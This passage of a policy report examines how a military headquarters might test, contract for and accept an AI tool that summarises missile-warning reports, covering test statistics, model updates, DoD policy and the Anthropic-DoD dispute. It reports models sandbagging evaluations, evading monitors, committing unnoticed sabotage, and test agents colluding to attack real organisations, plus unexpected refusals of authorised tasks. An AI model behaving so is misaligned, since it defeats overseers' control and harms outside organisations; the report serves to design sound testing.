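Mistaking real use for a test could also cause trouble in service. The models in OpenAI's study sometimes described real work as a test. During a real attack, a model might be more likely than at any other time to behave as if it were being tested, because the reports would be unprecedented and would resemble the exercises and fictional crises in its training data. Nobody has measured this, but the headquarters could check whether a model mentions testing more often as the reports become more alarming.

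### What a pass is still worth

Under the rule of three, 3,000 cases without an omission would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the omission rate. If the model recognised 57% of the cases as tests, the lowest figure for the six OpenAI models, and the headquarters discarded those cases, the remaining 1,290 would support a limit of about 1 in 430. If the model recognised 83.7%, 489 cases would remain and the limit would be about 1 in 160. These limits hold only if the testers know which cases the model recognised.

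Giving recognised cases no weight is probably too strict. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. The headquarters could therefore use such a test to choose between two tools, but the test alone couldn't show that either tool meets its error limit.

A model could also do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a poor result might help a model avoid monitoring or improve its chances of being deployed. A low cyberattack score would then falsely reassure a headquarters planning to connect the model to other systems.

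Testers hoped to deal with such problems by reading the model's reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When told to evade monitors, Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. According to thezvi, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

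Monitors can instead check what a model does. Forkast reports that Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the models' actions. Checking actions suits the warning-summary tool, whose main action is to write a page that officers can compare with the original reports. Help Net Security describes a harder case, in which a military system keeps perfect logs and confirms messages with an ally while its internal reasoning disregards those confirmations. No instrument can detect a model's intentions the way arms inspectors could once use a neutron signature to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one.

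More realistic tests should help. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. The headquarters could go further and run the tool on live reports for several months, with officers marking its summaries afterwards and nobody using them for decisions. The model would then receive exactly what it would receive in service. But the period would almost certainly include no attack, so the headquarters would still depend on invented reports for the most important cases, and a model may recognise them as invented.

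### What the escaped tests show about a military range

In 2026, models broke out of several evaluations and reached the systems of real organisations. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

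Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Both companies then tightened their controls. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its stored models. It now monitors Astra-based models whenever they are used with tools, and staff on call can stop the work. Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection.

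A summary tool that can only read reports and display a page is unlikely to break into anything. But a leak from its tests could do more harm than a leak from a commercial one, because an invented attack might reach a live warning screen, as exercise data did in 1979. A military test range should therefore have at least these features:

- The test machines have no physical connection to the internet or to any live military network. Software settings alone aren't enough, since the Anthropic breaches began with faulty configurations.
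- The answer key and the scoring software run on a separate machine that the model can't reach.
- The range contains working copies of the databases, message systems and other services that the tool expects, with false passwords that open nothing real.
- Software records every message between models and blocks any channel that the test plan doesn't list.
- A person on duty can stop the whole test at once, and the alarms that alert her respond to the models' actions as well as their reasoning.
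- Every invented report has an exercise mark that the model can't remove and that live systems automatically reject.
- Before anyone reuses a machine or moves a file off the range, a separate team checks for anything the model left behind.

Isolation makes it harder to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that an environment is artificial, and newer models detect them more easily. A test range built from crude imitations would be safe, but its results might be meaningless. It is better to install the watch floor's actual software on the isolated machines and feed it recordings of real reports, although this costs more and requires everyone who works on the range to have a clearance.

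The table sets out what a buyer could substitute for each commercial practice when a tool's output may reach a nuclear decision.

| Commercial practice | Nuclear-related need | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of whether the public can misuse the model | Accurate work for an authorised officer while an enemy controls some of the input | Red-teaming with hidden instructions and plausible lies in the tool's own sources |
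| Success rates of 50% or 80% on long tasks | Errors in at most 1 case in 1,000 or 10,000 | Thousands of independent cases, and a separate check against the sensors |
| Unclassified tasks | Evidence from the kinds of secret report the tool will read | A secret set of cases that a government institute runs on every bidder's model |
| Tests of an early version or a special configuration | Evidence about the exact tool in service | A full rerun on the delivered version, with its filters and database |
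| Results that the seller selects and publishes | A verdict from someone with no stake in the sale | Assessors whom the buyer appoints, with the seller's reported failures as a starting point |
| Tests that the model may recognise | The same behaviour in a test and in a real alarm | Months of silent running on live reports, and less weight for cases the model recognises |
| Isolation that depends on software settings | No route from a test to a live warning system | A physically separate range with copies of the real software |

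## Contracts, model updates and the decision to accept

A headquarters can run every test described so far and still have to keep a tool that fails. If the contract for its warning-summary tool specifies only "an AI summarisation service", a supplier whose tool omits 1 contradicting report in 100 has met its terms. Goussac and Boulanin call the contracting stage a critical opportunity because that is when the buyer settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

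### Terms that give a test force

The figures in this table are illustrative, like those in the specification.

| Term | Possible wording | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access for testers | The buyer's auditors and red team may inspect the weights, logs and development records, and may attack the tool | The supplier's standard terms forbid the red team's attacks |
| Test data | The buyer owns the test cases, the summaries and the officers' marks, and the supplier may not train on them | The next version has already seen the answers |
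| Fixed version | The supplier delivers one set of weights, and software checks their fingerprint every time the tool starts | The tool in service is not the one that passed |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, filters or database, with a list of differences | Summaries change overnight and nobody knows why |
| Retests | The buyer chooses which tests to repeat, and the supplier pays for repeats after a failure | The two sides argue over the cost, and nobody runs the test |
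| Incident reports | The supplier reports within 24 hours any serious fault that it or another customer finds in the same model | The buyer learns of the fault during a crisis |
| Refusal and withdrawal | The buyer pays nothing for a version that misses a threshold, and may return to the last accepted version or end the contract | The supplier already has its money and little reason to repair the tool |

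Several of these terms cost money. A supplier will charge for maintaining an old version for one customer, and some developers will refuse to let outsiders inspect their weights at any price. But a threshold fixed in advance also protects suppliers from a buyer that changes its mind after the test.

Data ownership is easy to overlook. According to War on the Rocks, DoD often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts didn't secure the rights. Lacking those rights would also harm testing. In a year of service, the watch floor would collect about 7,300 summaries, and the ones that officers corrected would make excellent new test cases. If the supplier owned them, the headquarters would lose them when it changed suppliers.

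Withdrawing the tool gets harder the longer officers use it. After a year, some of them may never have worked a busy night without it. The headquarters should therefore have each crew work an occasional shift from the plain list of reports. Otherwise the headquarters may depend on the tool too much to use its right to withdraw it.

### One update, from notice to decision

In this invented example, the watch floor has used the tool for seven months when the supplier gives notice that it wants to replace the tool's language model with a newer one.

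The auditors start with the list of differences. The supplier has changed the model, as announced, but has also shortened the tool's instructions and installed a new content filter.

Testers then rerun the two main tests, using 3,000 cases that contain a contradicting report and 30,000 that show no attack. With 100 copies of the tool, this takes under an hour, but marking the summaries takes much longer. Before the first test, the officers agreed on what each case shows, so checking a new summary might take one minute instead of five. Even so, checking all 33,000 would take 550 hours, or about three and a half weeks for four officers. That would use up most of the 30 days that DoD allows for adopting a new frontier model and leave little time for repairs.

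| Test | Accepted version | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions in 3,000 cases with a contradicting report | 0 | 6 |
| False "attack" summaries in 30,000 cases without an attack | 0 | 0 |
| Successes in 400 repeats of known red-team attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Reports an hour before errors rise sharply | 90 | 130 |

The update handles far more reports, and the supplier can truthfully advertise it as an improvement. But it omits 1 contradicting report in 500, which is twice the limit, so the headquarters rejects it and keeps using the accepted version.

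When officers read the six failures, they find that each contradiction was a single hedged phrase, such as "not confirmed by radar". The supplier traces the fault to the shortened instructions and restores the old ones. The repaired version then passes all 3,000 cases. This is weaker evidence than the first pass, because the supplier now knows what kind of case its tool failed. The headquarters should have written 6,000 cases at the start and kept half in reserve for testing repairs.

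If the repaired version also passes the reserve cases, the headquarters runs a short crew trial, because officers may catch fewer planted errors in summaries that read more smoothly. Finally, it runs both versions on live reports for two weeks while officers use only the old one. This produces about 280 cases, five or six of which contain a contradiction. That sample is large enough to reveal a broken sensor link but far too small to reveal a rare error.

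Frequent updates create a statistical problem as well. A version slightly worse than the omission limit has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 cases by luck. If the supplier submitted such a version every month, and testers used new cases each time, the chance that at least one would pass within a year is:

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 46%

Testers would need about 5,500 clean cases for each update to bring that chance down to 5%. If the headquarters considered only two updates a year, the chance would fall to about 10% without any extra cases. It therefore makes sense to skip updates that don't fix anything the watch floor needs fixed, although the supplier still has to repair security faults in the surrounding software.

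### What should trigger a retest

A full retest after every change would be wasteful, so the contract should match the tests to the change.

| Change | Minimum retest before use |
| --- | --- |
| Security repair to the server | A few hundred cases, and a check of every sensor link |
| New instructions or filters | Both main tests and all known red-team attacks |
| New or retrained model | The same, plus an audit of what changed, new attacks, stress tests and a crew trial |
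| New sensor or type of report | New cases from that source, alone and in combination with others |
| New users or recipients | A new specification and assurance case |
| No change for six months | Recent cases from service and a repeat of the crew trial |

The last row is there because the reports and the officers' habits can change even when the software doesn't.

DoD has recently set a looser rule for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That is reasonable for a minor hardware change, such as a replaced bracket, but nobody can reliably tell before a test whether a change to a language model creates new risk. In the example,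 the supplier probably thought its shorter instructions were harmless. A contract for a language-model tool should therefore treat any change to the model, instructions or filters as material.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Hegseth issued DoD's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, directing the department to become "AI-first". The strategy sets a 30-day deadline for frontier models but, War on the Rocks reports, leaves the method of meeting it to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board to waive requirements that aren't set by statute, including those on testing, contracting and hiring. DoD's own manuals aren't statutes, so on this description the board could waive the manual on operational tests of AI, but no public record cited here shows whether it has.

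The strategy set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of DoD's priority AI projects. According to the commentary, DoD missed it and has said nothing about the projects' status.

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, followed on 5 June. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", test AI rigorously, and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines these terms only broadly, so each buyer still has to set its own thresholds.

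One of the memorandum's orders would help the watch floor directly. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or degrade a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This amounts to a presidential order for a fixed version and notice of changes. The requirement fits badly with AI sold as a continuously updated service, unless the supplier lets the customer hold back updates. The memorandum doesn't define which modifications are material, so the contract has to specify them.

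Applying the order too literally is risky, because the headquarters will want to hear at once if a supplier discovers a dangerous fault in its model. The supplier shouldn't be able to switch the tool off remotely, but it should have to send a warning so that an officer can.

NSPM-11 also gave DoD and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard TEVV methodologies to two senior officials. DoD was to act through the director of the National Security Agency. By the same date, agencies had to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors. None of the public sources cited here reports that the methodologies are finished, but the order called for publication only "where appropriate", so they may exist in secret. A planned AI test range depends on money from Congress.

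War on the Rocks complains that the memorandum provided no funds and named no office responsible for assurance. The second complaint is only partly fair, because the memorandum names the officials who must write the methods but no one to apply them to a particular tool. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, so suppliers may first encounter them in a tender.

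### Directive 3000.09 and the October templates

NSPM-11 ordered DoD to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. DoD does not appear to have published the update by mid-November, so the 2023 version probably remains in force.

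Goussac and Boulanin explain that the directive requires senior approval before formal development and fielding. Senior officials can therefore still refuse a weapon that does badly in its tests.

Whether the directive covers software depends on whether the software counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that DoD treat AI as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Some uses of a platform like Maven might then need the directive's tests and approvals. That would close a gap, since a commander can do as much harm with a wrong target list as with a faulty drone. The warning-summary tool would remain outside the directive, so the headquarters would still have to write safeguards for it into the contract.

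Goussac and Boulanin describe a 2022 DoD strategy document that calls for "standard AI contract language" covering independent testing, repairs when a system can't be used in line with DoD's principles, and monitoring in service.

The standard wording that DoD issued in October 2026 instead carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and a related White House budget office memorandum. MeriTalk reports that it covers two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of an ideology. The three attachments to DoD's guidance help officials choose which documents to request, write the solicitation and write the contract.

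A contractor that receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. DoD intends the provisions to be material terms, which gives it grounds to act if the contractor doesn't correct the problem. The guidance also covers subcontractors. Officials may ask for information about training, evaluations and filters, and may adjust the provisions' wording to suit the risk and complexity of a purchase.

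Whatever the merits of the order behind it, this procedure is close to what safety testing needs. A summary that drops "possible" from a report fails to acknowledge uncertainty, so the headquarters could reasonably raise it as a truth-seeking violation. But the deadline is 15 business days, or three weeks, and the watch floor would produce about 420 more summaries in that time. The templates as reported also contain no error rates. The headquarters could keep the procedure, shorten the deadline to a day and add its own thresholds.

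### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

The act for fiscal year 2026 is law. It requires the AI security framework discussed earlier.

The House and Senate still have to agree on one text of the act for 2027 and pass it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, after debates that touched on Pentagon acquisition, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in the Senate. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers and the parties disagree about total defence spending. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time,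 according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Section 917 of the Senate committee's version could change who tests autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that it would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Hegseth is pursuing a similar command by October 2027. Putting testers beside the people who will use the weapons should make trials quicker and more realistic. But the command would be judging equipment that it wants to field, so an outside office would need to review its results.

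### Who is left to do the testing

DOT&E is the natural choice for that review, but it has shrunk. Hegseth cut its staff by roughly half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change, according to War on the Rocks. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. According to the same commentary, it also hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The armed services' own test organisations may still test a programme that leaves the list, but without DOT&E's independent oversight.

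CDAO's Responsible AI office has in practice taken on much of the assurance work. It began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. War on the Rocks concludes that DoD has far too little capacity to evaluate generative AI independently, which is why the department relies on vendors' benchmarks.

In the update example, suppose four developers each release four models a year and DoD wants to test all 16 for this one use. At 550 hours each, marking alone would take 8,800 hours, or the full-time work of about five officers. A shared pool could spread the work over many headquarters, but DoD would have to recruit people for it. War on the Rocks says that a security clearance takes the better part of a year, and that DoD lacks both machine-learning engineers and contracting officers who know how to buy AI by usage.

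### The dispute with Anthropic

A buyer also has to know whether the model will do what an authorised user asks. DoD and Anthropic have been in court over this since the spring of 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account of its dispute with DoD. DoD began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Negotiations failed, and on 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

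DoD holds that a private company should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. It also fears, for two reasons, that a defence system built on Claude might fail when forces need it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court found that restrictions trained into Claude had already prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested. DoD and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

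Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions. He says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company also argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

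The courts have so far split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked a government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that DoD had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

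On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government asked the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, DoD may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

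Tests could partly settle each side's claim, but they cannot settle who should decide which uses are acceptable. An unexpected refusal is a reliability failure, and testers can measure how often it happens by sending a model thousands of authorised requests. They should do this with every supplier's model, because other developers also train models to refuse some requests. Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons can also be tested, and Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic trials of such weapons.

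A War on the Rocks commentary calls it problematic to leave such policy decisions to companies, but also argues that DoD's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation. The commentary raises the concern that DoD will now favour vendors that impose fewer limits while it is least able to check their products.

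Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would obviously affect the warning-summary tool. The headquarters should still require any supplier to list every restriction built into its model and to agree not to add more without notice and a retest.

### Speed against assurance

The argument for speed is strong. Goussac and Boulanin report that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. The F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from concept to first delivery. A force that tested drones at that pace would send its soldiers to war with obsolete equipment, and some would die as a result.

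Delay also does harm on the watch floor. At 20 cases a day, with 1 in 50 including a contradicting report, about 146 such reports arrive each year. If officers miss 10% of them now and would miss only 2% with a good tool, a year's delay means about 12 more missed reports.

An untested tool might be worse than none, however. Suppose there is a chance q that the tool is bad, and officers who rely on a bad one miss 20%. Using it at once and waiting lead to the same number of missed reports if:

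0.02(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.1

This gives q = 44%. If the headquarters thinks the chance of a bad tool is lower than 44%, the calculation favours using the tool immediately. But the calculation treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out false "attack" summaries, one of which could do more harm than all the missed reports together. It is a reasonable guide for a tool that summarises maintenance records, but not for one used in missile warning.

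How much of the delay comes from testing also matters. A four-week retest would cause the watch floor to miss about one contradicting report. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Accrediting computing facilities takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. If those figures are typical, DoD could save far more time by speeding up these approvals than by skipping tests. The commentary welcomes the removal of many old barriers. Congress has written both continuous authorisation and the sharing of approvals between services into law, though the commentary describes the sharing as still largely aspirational.

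Testing can speed up adoption. When nobody has identified how a model fails, its users tend to discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. An officer who has seen the results of a crew trial knows which of the model's summaries to check and which she can usually rely on.

The counter-drone memorandum sets a sensible middle course for weapons that soldiers need immediately. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials must give interim or time-limited approval while others finish the paperwork. They must also reuse another service's results from tests of the same configuration and use. A warning-summary tool would rarely qualify for interim use, because a few early tests can't show that the risk of a very rare error is low. But one headquarters could reuse another's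 results if both ran the same version on similar reports.

### What Ukraine and Britain changed

Ukraine has done the most to shorten the route from supplier to soldier. Goussac and Boulanin describe Brave1, a state-led programme that began in April 2023 and runs an online market where military units choose from more than 1,000 products, including drones, ground robots and surveillance software. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Ukraine has published few details of it. The government does not intend to regulate military AI because it fears rules would slow innovation.

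In effect, front-line units do much of the testing. If a drone loses its target, the unit sees it the same day and can buy a different model next time. This works when failures are frequent and visible and do little harm. A watch floor could use a warning tool for years without learning how it behaves in a real attack, so letting each unit buy its own tools would make buying faster but wouldn't give the watch floor this feedback.

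Britain has kept central control and set time limits. Its 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Teams are to deliver a minimum usable version quickly and then improve it. The model adds expert checks at the start of each programme, but it doesn't specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit in. The ministry applies those commitments through JSP 936, which led each command to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

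In November 2025 the ministry also began to build shared test equipment, launching a pilot called AI Model Arena with the British company Advai. The platform compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The pilot is too new to judge, but it should make the ministry less dependent on vendors' own results.

The United States has also tried to speed up purchasing. The Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using agreements that bypass the usual federal purchasing rules. DoD said its policies on ethics and autonomous weapons still applied. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how officials were supposed to carry out those policies in so little time.

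Of these approaches, Britain's step-by-step delivery would suit the watch floor best, but it should be changed so that the minimum version of a warning tool does a smaller job reliably. For ordinary programs, the minimum version is often a rough version of the full product. The supplier could first deliver software that only sorts reports, then a tool that summarises sensor data, and add intercepted messages only after the red team had failed to exploit them. Each step would need its own specification and test, but officers would have something useful within months.

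### Who signs

Someone has to accept the tool, accept it for a narrower use, or reject it. Under the counter-drone memorandum, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no matching rule for approvals. If there is none, approving takes less work than rejecting, which gives a busy official a reason to approve.

The person who accepts the warning-summary tool should specify the exact version, the permitted use, the tests it passed and every unresolved doubt. She should not be the officer who asked for the tool or the manager who has to deliver it on time. Because others would share the risk that the headquarters is accepting, she should also come from a more senior level, one responsible for the whole warning system.

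Her approval should expire, perhaps after six months. If nobody has produced new test results by then, the software should switch back to the plain list of reports.
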